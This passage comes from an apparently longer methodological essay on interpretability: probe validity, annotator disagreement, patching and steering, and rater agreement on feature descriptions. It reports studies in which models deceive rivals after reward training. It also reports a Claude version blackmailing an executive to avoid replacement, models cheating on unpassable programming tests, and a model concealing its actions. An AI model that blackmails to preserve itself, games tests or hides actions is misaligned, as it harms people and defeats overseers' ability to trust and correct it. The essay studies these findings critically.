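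The weakest part of the study is the check on the edits. Two language models judged each edit, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted, which ranged from 41% for the restaurant reviews to 93% for the biographies. Agreement between the two models was poor to moderate (kappa 0.06 to 0.55, depending on the kind of edit), mostly because one model was much stricter. Requiring both to accept is cautious, but it doesn't catch mistakes they share. Two other language models rated 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty, for example because the edit changed the strength of the opinion. Only the restaurant reviews had human labels, which supported 94% of the accepted pairs.

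The ranking of probes by sensitivity changed little when Klein used looser filters, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ in sensitivity is better supported than the exact figures in the table. The finding covers only linear probes on two fairly small models, and only the nuisances Klein named. For example, a service probe that ignores food might still respond to complaints about prices.

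### Control tasks and simple baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what a model represents. Their control tasks give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

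They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could have memorised most of the labels. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

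A control task tests how well a probe can memorise labels, regardless of what the real labels mean. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on annotator A's toxicity labels and another on B's. If A and B call the same share of comments toxic, the same control task serves for both, and the probe that reproduces its annotator's labels more accurately has the higher selectivity. Higher selectivity doesn't show whose standard is closer to toxicity. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong for a contested label, because a probe that detects swearing could be highly selective on labels that treat swearing as toxic.

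*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions even the narrower reading, which assumes that only the probe can explain success on random labels. On that assumption, the paper's own probing method, which scored 74.5% on them, would be the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The activations could also contribute to that success, since they usually retain the identity of each word, which is all the random labels depend on.

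Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two reference points instead. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. Garg reports how far the probe gets from the floor to the ceiling:

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In one experiment with a known floor and ceiling, the probe explained 64% of the variation in its target on familiar data and 40% on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell from 82% to 47%, while the floor rose from 1% to 9%, so the probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the new data. The raw drop came from less informative data rather than a worse representation.

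Garg also revisited four influential probing studies, which had reported that language models internally represent geography, truth, positions in the board game Othello and users' demographic traits. Some of these claims held up when compared with a floor calculated from the text alone, but the text largely explained others. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends both kinds of control: a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences.

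For a toxicity probe, the floor could be a classifier that only checks for swear words on a list. If that classifier scored 86% and the probe scored 88%, the probe would add little. But a floor covers only the shortcuts the researcher thought to include. If annotators also tended to mark sarcasm as toxic, a probe that learned to do the same would score above the floor as a result.

### Training labels that fit two properties

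Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a case in which the training labels fit two different properties equally well, even though nobody disputes any label. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true value is always the answer the model should give, so a "truth" probe trained only on those conversations would be identical to one trained to predict that answer.

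With rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must sum to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score for truth doesn't show that the model had stopped representing it, since probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

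The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, as well as correct labels for rival conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probes may have been reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value from two quantities and a rule. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, but no model in that version deceived rivals reliably.

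Ally-trained probes don't always follow the prescribed answer. Their AUROCs for truth were 0.815 on a Llama model and 0.969 on a Mistral model, both of which gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth. In another test, Jayabahu compared two ally-trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted with the prompt under test and the other with a reference prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the first had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second had one of 0.986.

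Training and testing a toxicity probe only on comments that every annotator labelled the same way has the same problem. This filtering removes many random label errors, but it also removes every comment on which the annotators' standards conflict. On the comments that remain, two probes that follow conflicting standards can both be perfectly accurate.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

In some studies the researcher assigns the labels by writing the prompts. Researchers find a direction for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. Many different prompts fit each description. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each, combined them into 36 pairs and put the same tasks in all of them. Noël then measured how well each pair's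 direction separated 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment.

Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to 0.939, depending on the pair of prompts. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies that disagreed about the sign both had results within this range. These correlations were not just noise, although extreme values are easy to get with four models. When Noël scored the pairs on separate halves of the 400 prompts, the trends rose and fell for largely the same pairs in both halves. Both signs also appeared in two other model families.

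The directions also differed between prompt pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.9995 for directions built from the same pair of prompts with different tasks, but only 0.37 for directions built from different pairs.

Differences between models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed with the prompt, which more test items can't fix. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine pairs of prompts, assuming that models differ as much as published scores imply. The estimate is based on four models from one family, and the sizes of these effects were different in the other families.

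The 400 scoring prompts are also confounded by vocabulary. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also adapted the control task by scrambling the labels used to build a published direction. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation but still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

Noël's results show that a researcher's choice of wording can determine what counts as announcing a test, just as an annotator's standard determines what counts as toxic. Readers cannot see that choice from a single reported score. The results concern the measurement and do not establish whether models recognise tests.

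### What contested items can show

Contested items, which competent annotators label differently, are a poor basis for a single accuracy score, but they can help to show which standard a probe's score follows. Annotators seem to have applied different standards in the hate speech dataset HateXplain, where they labelled posts and marked the words that supported their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the content was hateful or only offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words, and the overlap was not significantly different from that of pairs who chose the same label. Many of the annotators who disagreed seem to have noticed the same evidence but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

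Suppose two standards, A and B, agree on 800 of 1,000 comments. A researcher compares a trained probe's predictions with both.

| Comments | Number | Probe matches A | Probe matches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agree | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Standards disagree | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79%) | 930 (93%) |

The 800 agreed comments contribute equally to both scores, so the whole 14-point gap comes from the other 200. On those, the probe matches B 85% of the time (95% interval about 80% to 90%). This supports the claim that the probe's score follows B more closely than A on comments like these.

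The significance of a better match with B depends on the probe's training labels. If the researcher trained the probe on B's labels, a better match with B is expected. The result is more informative if the probe learned only from comments on which A and B agree, since those labels favour neither standard. But Jayabahu's two probes on Llama were equally accurate on the kind of data they were trained on and still disagreed on other data. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with several training samples and fitting methods, and check whether the probes still match B better.

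The threshold can also produce a misleading result. If A calls all 200 contested comments toxic and B calls none of them toxic, a probe that rarely predicts "toxic" will match B on most of them, whatever its score responds to. Such a probe should also miss many comments that both standards call toxic, so the researcher can check whether most of the 40 errors on agreed comments are misses of this kind. Including contested comments that only B calls toxic also helps. The researcher can also check whether the contested comments' scores are closer to those of clearly toxic comments or clearly harmless ones.

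A score of 93% doesn't show that B is the better definition of toxicity or that the probe measures B exactly. The probe's predictions might match a third standard even better, such as whether a comment insults the person it addresses. To find out, the researcher needs to test the probe on comments where B and the third standard disagree.

The score also doesn't show that the model uses B, or uses the decoded information at all. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), removing features that supported a probe's score lowered the score but usually left the model's next word unchanged.

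*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used conflicting labels to test what correctness probes measure. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether their own answers were correct. An answer's actual correctness and the model's judgement of it usually agree, so only correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses can show which of the two a probe follows.

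Lu built a direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the models' judgements. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Lu then applied the direction from one subject to cases in the other where the model's judgement conflicted with the label. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874). Although the labels recorded correctness, the direction tended to follow the model's judgement when the two conflicted.

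Lu selected confident judgements on questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in normal use. Lu also tested directions built from averages, and a classifier trained to track correctness might do so better.

### Properties that have no agreed name

Human disagreement might seem irrelevant if a model tracks a clear property for which people have no agreed word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and models have different concepts. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched sentiment labels reasonably well, and suggest calling the neuron's concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, with *M* for machine. The new name is a reminder that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways researchers have not yet found.

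*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) gives a small example. The researchers trained a new word that made Gemma-3-4B-IT answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". The paper calls this a machine-only synonym, a word that affects the model in a way people wouldn't expect from its ordinary meaning.

Low agreement about "toxic" doesn't show that a model lacks a well-defined property, as the objection says. But if that property isn't what people mean by toxicity, accuracy on toxicity labels is only indirect evidence for it. The researcher needs to say what the property is and test that description. Suppose the description is "insults the person being addressed". The researcher can ask people to apply this rule to new comments, measure their agreement, and check whether the probe's output matches the rule on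 comments where the rule and ordinary toxicity labels conflict. If it does, the claim should use the new description instead of "toxicity".

Some properties may be hard to describe but possible to teach by example. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts and got better at solving similar ones. The researchers could test the concepts without first agreeing on names for them. Four players are a small sample, though, and chess is an easier case than toxicity because a move's success doesn't depend on how anyone defines the concept behind it.

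Searching for a property without labels doesn't avoid the problem. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) examined methods meant to find a model's knowledge by looking for directions that behave consistently, as knowledge should. They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition of one leading method. In their experiments, the methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, and in several settings that feature was not knowledge.

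## What ablation and patching experiments can settle

Ablation and patching test whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. If removing a direction makes a model insult people less often, the direction affects insults, even if annotators disagreed about the comments the researcher used to find it.

Human judgement still decides which inputs the researcher contrasts, which outputs count as insults and what to call the direction afterwards.

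### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table shows their refusal example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
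| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | After a successful jailbreak, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

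Most ablation and patching experiments belong to the middle level, because they measure an average effect over a set of prompts. Suppose patching one group of attention heads turns refusals into compliance. Another group might have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the first group is the only mechanism. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because other components may compensate for the missing one. Patching from refused prompts into accepted ones and the reverse helps, but it doesn't rule out alternative pathways.

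Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same prompt with one change. Claims that a component is necessary or unique are much harder to check because they also concern every alternative to it.

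Steering is another intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model generates text. If this reliably produces refusals, the direction can be used to control refusal, but it may still mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### How often papers overstate their evidence

Joshi and colleagues also audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned one level to each claim's method and one to its wording. Probing counted as association, while patching, ablation and steering counted as intervention. For wording, "is decodable from" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. They flagged a claim as a possible overclaim when its wording had a higher level than its method.

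By this measure, 53.5% of the claims went beyond their evidence (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically when a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". Of all claims, 12.4% were two levels too high, for example when a probing paper says that a model "encodes" something. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

Judging overclaiming is itself an annotation task, and the annotators were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of labels with some human oversight. When the same model repeated the task from a fixed prompt, the overclaiming rate fell to 41.9%. Across the seven models that labelled every claim, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the researchers' preset target of 0.6. All seven agreed on whether a claim went too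 far in only 48% of cases.

The interval of 44% to 63% reflects uncertainty from which papers were sampled, not from this disagreement. Much of the disagreement is systematic. The models' average levels for methods were similar, from 1.62 to 1.78 on a scale of 1 to 3, but their averages for wording ranged from 2.12 to 2.56. The two models with the highest averages for wording, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large, also found the most overclaiming.

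The paper's instructions for annotators treat "encodes", the most important verb, as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist, a probing paper that says "encodes" would not be overclaiming.

The annotators also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims that depended only on the word "the" or on conventional verbs lowers the main rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. The audit does show that readers could often take a claim to mean more than the experiment established, though how often depends on how strictly they read a few common verbs.

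### Sentiment directions in 2023

Tigges and colleagues worked with models that are very small by today's standards, but their experiments show where labels matter. They used templates such as "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it", filled with two positive or two negative words. Annotators would rarely disagree that "incredible" is positive and "horrible" is negative. Five methods of finding a sentiment direction from the adjectives produced similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

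The researchers then patched along a single direction. They replaced a positive text's value along that direction with a negative text's and checked whether the model's answer flipped. They repeated the test with phrases from the film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Direction | Answers flipped, templates | Answers flipped, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for patching | 100% | 53.5% |
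| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Patching the directions changes the model's output on real reviews far more than patching a random direction does, but far less than it does on templates. Sentiment in reviews may be spread over more words and layers than a patch at one layer can reach. Reviews may also express kinds of approval that a handful of adjectives doesn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

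For the reviews, Tigges and colleagues kept only phrases that the model already classified in line with the human label, which removed 17% of them. On the remaining phrases, the label matches the model's original answer, so any loss of accuracy is the share of answers that changed. The same is true of the ablation described earlier, which used a larger model and only reviews it classified correctly. In that experiment, ablating the direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one point. Even if some of the human labels were wrong, ablating the direction changed 38% of the model's answers.

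Because of this selection, the results don't cover the discarded reviews. The model may have misread some of them, but others probably had labels that people would dispute.

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model had gathered information about the preceding phrase at the comma. This would have been hard to discover with labels alone, because an annotator labelling single tokens would call a comma neutral.

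The evidence for calling the direction "sentiment" is weaker than the evidence for its effect. GPT-4 classified the tokens with the most extreme values along each direction, and its answers matched the expected sentiment 78% to 89% of the time. The researchers gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check and suspect the direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment.

The choice of contrasting inputs limits what a feature's name can mean. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that matches labels for honesty. If the honest examples are also more formal, the same data support calling it "formality". Patching between those examples would not show which name is right, because each patch would change both properties.

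### Emotion vectors from stories written to order

GoEmotions shows that annotators agree poorly about many emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used generated stories instead of labelling existing text. For each of 171 emotions, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The model was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Each story's label is the emotion named in the instructions, so there is no annotator agreement to measure.

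To get a vector for "desperate", the researchers averaged Claude's activations over the desperate stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

A separate question from agreement is whether the stories show the intended emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues inspected ten stories for each of thirty emotions by hand but, as Hollowell (2026) points out in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, did not disclose the number of coders or any measure of reliability. For the replication, Hollowell had the same Claude model write new stories and judged that 298 of a sample of 300 clearly showed the intended emotion. Hollowell was the only coder, so this check has no agreement figure either.

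Judging whether a story fits a given word is also easier than choosing the word. The list of 171 words includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified". In one published story for "afraid", the narrator mixes up some training materials and can barely look at a new colleague. Many readers would probably call that "nervous". Such overlaps matter for a claim about one particular emotion, though hardly for a contrast between fear and calm.

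Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the vectors on other material. In a large collection of documents, the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the matching emotion. The vectors' main axis of variation correlated with people's ratings of the pleasantness of 45 of the emotions (r = 0.81). Hollowell found a similar correlation (0.72) in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. These ratings reintroduce human judgement, although people rated the emotion words and not the stories.

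A more demanding test changed only the dose in a prompt where a user says they took Tylenol. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. Emotional vocabulary can't explain this, because the rest of the wording stayed the same.

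Vocabulary may explain much of the evidence from the stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors also predicted the emotion of stories on new topics, even though the stories were not allowed to name it. One published "desperate" story, about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, avoids the word but uses many others that often appear near it. Directions built from stories still outperformed those built from the emotion words alone, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. The original stories are not public, so the paper tested the procedure, not Claude's own vectors.

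Sofroniew and colleagues rejected one of their own probes, which they had trained to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe scored between 39% and 83% depending on the type of dialogue, while guessing would score 7%. But the documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers decided it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

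In one steering experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering, 72% when steered towards "desperate", and 0% when steered away from it. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it.

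### When the grader makes mistakes

Each of these rates depends on a person or program deciding what counts as blackmail or cheating. Suppose a researcher ablates a toxicity direction, and a classifier grades the model's replies before and after. On ordinary text, the classifier catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 40% of the original replies are toxic, it flags 39% of them all as toxic. The table shows what it might flag after the ablation.

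| Grader's errors on the altered text | True toxic share | Reported toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 40% → 20% | 39% → 22% |
| Catches only 60% of toxic replies | 40% → 40% | 39% → 27% |
| Catches 95%, but flags 25% of harmless replies | 40% → 20% | 39% → 39% |

In the first row, the errors multiply the true effect by 0.85 (0.90 minus 0.05), so a fall of 20 points looks like one of 17. Random label errors cause the same kind of shrinkage in comparisons between probes. In the second row, the ablation has garbled the text, so the classifier misses more insults and the measured effect is 12 points when the true effect is zero. In the third, the classifier labels odd phrasing as hostile, which completely hides a real effect.

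Altering activations often produces odd text. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "calm" as it answered a greeting, one reply began "Hello. How can you help you with the situation." A toxicity classifier trained on ordinary comments may score such sentences differently from fluent ones. Lee and colleagues measured a fall in Perspective scores after subtracting their toxicity direction. This fall is easiest to interpret if Perspective is equally accurate on continuations generated with and without the subtraction.

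Large effects are harder to attribute to grading error. If steering had left the true rate of blackmail at 22%, a grader would have had to mark about 64% of the harmless transcripts as blackmail to report 72%, which is hard to believe of any competent grader. A change of five points would require much less error.

The grading rule can also distort an effect when annotators apply it correctly. Under the strongest steering away from "calm", Claude often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. Sofroniew and colleagues did not count this as blackmail, though they describe it as misaligned and even more extreme. The measured effect of "angry" peaked at moderate strength and then declined, partly because an angrier Claude exposed the affair at once. Two annotators could agree perfectly that neither email is blackmail. The decline for "angry" would probably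 be smaller or absent if the rule counted any harmful use of the affair.

To check for uneven errors, a researcher can mix replies from both conditions and have people grade a sample without being told which condition each reply came from, though odd phrasing may still give it away. The researcher should then calculate agreement between the people and the automated grader separately for each condition, since a pooled figure could hide a problem in one of them. Steering with a random direction is another useful control if it disturbs the text about as much as the direction under study. A random direction that leaves the text fluent can't show how the grader handles broken sentences.

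Some experiments don't need anyone to grade the output. Tigges and colleagues, for example, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Positive" and "Negative". This only works when the behaviour is a choice between a few known words.

### What a causal effect says about the name

The vector's effect on blackmail would be the same if it were called "number 38". Anthropic similarly defends the word "desperate" by saying that it refers to a specific, measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour. This is a good answer to the objection that disagreement about emotion labels undermines the steering results. A developer who wants less blackmail in these scenarios could use the vector without knowing what it represents.

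The steering results cover the version of Claude, the scenarios and the steering strengths that the researchers tested. Because the vector is named for desperation, a developer might also expect reassuring prompts to reduce blackmail, or a monitor for desperation to warn of other misconduct. Those predictions go beyond the cases tested, so they could fail even though the steering results are correct.

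Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. Claude may represent situations such as being under pressure with few options left, and the "desperate" vector may pick this up because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with the vector would increase cheating whether it tracks desperation or the situation.

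The way Claude wrote the stories is consistent with this reading. Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, which prevents a simple link between, say, eviction and despair. But the instructions told Claude to convey the emotion partly through "situational context", so a character who has to seem desperate tends to have debts, deadlines and few options that a calm character on the same topic doesn't have.

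Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, steering towards it should make Claude's text look desperate, but in the published example it did not. This is weak evidence against the emotional reading, since people can act out of desperation and still sound composed. Later experiments on Claude Mythos Preview provide stronger evidence, because vectors for "paranoia" and "perfectionist" both made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a personality trait, so a shared sense of risk may explain the result better than emotion does.

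Peiris suggests deciding between the two accounts by measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed its actions, for which Anthropic had reported only other kinds of internal evidence. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss that behaviour. But the result would not show what the "desperate" vector represents when a model cheats on a programming task. To test that, researchers could write stories in which a character with no options left stays calm and one with plenty of options despairs. They could then build one direction for the situation and another for the emotion, and compare their effects on cheating.

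Steering has helped correct a name in this way. Sofroniew and colleagues built a second set of vectors from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but shows another, hoping to find a representation of the hidden emotion. When they steered a grieving character towards hidden sadness, the character said "I'm fine" and asked to be left alone. A frightened character insisted that he wasn't afraid of anything. The vectors were also most active in documents where someone denied an emotion that the context suggested. The researchers therefore named them "emotion deflection" vectors, although the training data was labelled with the hidden emotion.

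## How far people and models agree on what a feature means

Researchers can correct a feature's name by steering, but they choose most names by reading the texts that activate the feature, so they are the annotators.

### Rating features by hand

A rater usually sees a page of texts with the activating words highlighted. The rater writes a short description and then says whether the feature is interpretable, often by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". These judgements are separate, so raters can agree that a feature is interpretable while disagreeing about what it means. If one describes it as "toxicity" and another as "profanity", both will answer "yes". Raters also tend to answer "yes" often, which makes chance agreement high.

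Studies from 2024 used several designs, most of which were not meant to measure agreement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced two kinds of sparse autoencoder, Gated and JumpReLU, and had people compare their features with those of other kinds without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. In the JumpReLU study, five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for 405 ratings. Every rater judged all the kinds, so a strict rater lowered every kind's score and the comparison stayed fair. But each feature got only one rating, so nobody can calculate agreement between raters.

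Kissane and colleagues studied features in the outputs of attention layers. Two of the researchers rated the features together, so there are no separate ratings to compare. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Agreement can be calculated from such ratings if several workers rate the same feature. The published result compares average ratings, which were higher for features than for neurons. Those averages could be the same whether or not the workers agreed about any particular feature.

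### Two specialists and forty features

DAFI, the system presented in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes what activates a feature, which words the model becomes more likely to produce when the feature is strengthened, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words like "cute". So that agreement could be measured, two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders each rated 40 features without seeing the other's answers or the system's scores.

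The specialists agreed closely on how plausible the described connection was. On a five-point scale, kappa was 0.84 in a weighted version that counts a one-point difference as only a sixteenth of a four-point one. Unweighted kappa was still 0.83 when the ratings were reduced to pass or fail, so the lenient weighting doesn't explain the high value. However, Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middling and high automated scores, which tends to raise kappa and may have done so here. Agreement may also have been higher because the specialists were judging ready-made descriptions, not writing their own.

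The specialists agreed less when they had to classify the relation between what activates a feature and what it promotes. They chose between "equivalent" (the same concept), "shift" (different but connected concepts) and "break" (no established connection). They gave the same label to 70% of the features, and kappa was 0.58. The published examples suggest why this is difficult:

| The feature responds to | It promotes | Published label |
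|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Equivalent |
| Legal citations | "Code", "amended", "enacted" | Shift |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Shift |
| "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" | Break |

If masonry terms express the same concept as construction materials, a reader could reasonably say that "enacted" and "amended" express the same concept as legal citations.

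Agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.576 imply that chance agreement was about 29%. It would have been at least a third if the specialists had used the three labels in the same proportions. With 40 features, it can be this low only if one specialist chose the same label in all 12 disagreements. That specialist used the label for 19 or 20 features, and the other agreed on only seven or eight of them. In 11 of the 12 disagreements, the second specialist chose the same alternative. Carelessness would not produce this pattern. The specialists seem to have drawn the boundary between two labels in different places, but the figures are not enough to identify which two labels.

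In a larger set of 215 features, Liu and colleagues classified 63.7% as shifts and 7.0% as breaks, using a language model and their own review. They conclude that 70.7% of the features have different input and output meanings. Another person's classification could change that figure considerably if the specialists disagreed about whether the meanings were equivalent. If they disagreed about whether a difference was a shift or a break, the figure would hardly change, since both count as different meanings.

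### Nine evaluators and an alpha near zero

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, got a very different result. They built a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which filters in an image classifier respond to dogs. People rated its explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. Nine people evaluated explanations of a model that generates faces, and nine evaluated explanations of the classifier. The explanations were not of sparse autoencoder features, but the task was similar because raters judged a verbal account of what a component does.

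Average alpha was 0.02 for the first model and −0.01 for the second. Yet two people's ratings of the same explanation were within a point of each other 78% of the time for the first model and 76% for the second. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low alphas to differences in expertise. Experts gave lower ratings than beginners, averaging 3.76 against 4.17 for the first model and 3.75 against 4.40 for the second. On this account, the raters agreed about relative quality but used the scale differently.

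Beginners, intermediates and experts gave different ratings on average, but the gap is too small to explain the low agreement. Only 32% of paired ratings matched exactly, and more than a fifth were at least two points apart. If the three groups were equal in size, the differences between their averages account for roughly 7% of the squared disagreement for the first model and 12% for the second. Removing those differences would still leave alpha close to zero.

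More likely, the ratings barely depended on which explanation people were rating. Suppose raters ignored the explanations and picked a 5 with probability 36%, a 4 with 40%, a 3 with 17%, a 2 with 6% and a 1 with 1%. Their average rating would be 4.04, and two raters would match exactly 32% of the time and be within a point of each other 77% of the time. Those figures are almost the same as the published ones, so the high rate of near agreement mainly shows that most people gave high ratings.

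The raters may still have paid attention to what they read. The same system wrote all the explanations from stored statistics, so they may have been about equally good, leaving little to agree on. Or some may have been better and the raters couldn't tell. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by including some explanations that belong to a different component. If people rated those much lower, that would show they can recognise a bad explanation, and alpha would rise.

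Chouman and colleagues also cite Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.26 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. If each of the nine raters contributed one ranking, random rankings would average 0.11, so 0.08 is not evidence of agreement. The rankings also compare the seven qualities, for example whether the explanations were rated more coherent than useful, so they do not show that people agreed on which explanations were best.

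Researchers can test whether annotators are using a scale differently by adjusting each person's ratings to a common scale and recalculating alpha. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) did this with five annotators who rated explanations for 30 news claims. Alpha rose from 0.13 to 0.30 for soundness and from 0.10 to 0.24 for informativeness, but hardly changed for misleadingness, going from 0.36 to 0.37. Some of the disagreement came from how people used the scale, but alpha stayed low after the adjustment.

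### When models write and score the descriptions

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model, the scorer, uses only that description to predict how the feature behaves on a set of texts. A good description should make the feature's behavior easy to predict.

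Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable four common scores are:

| Score | What the scorer does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature will respond | Correlation between predicted and actual activation |
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | AUROC |
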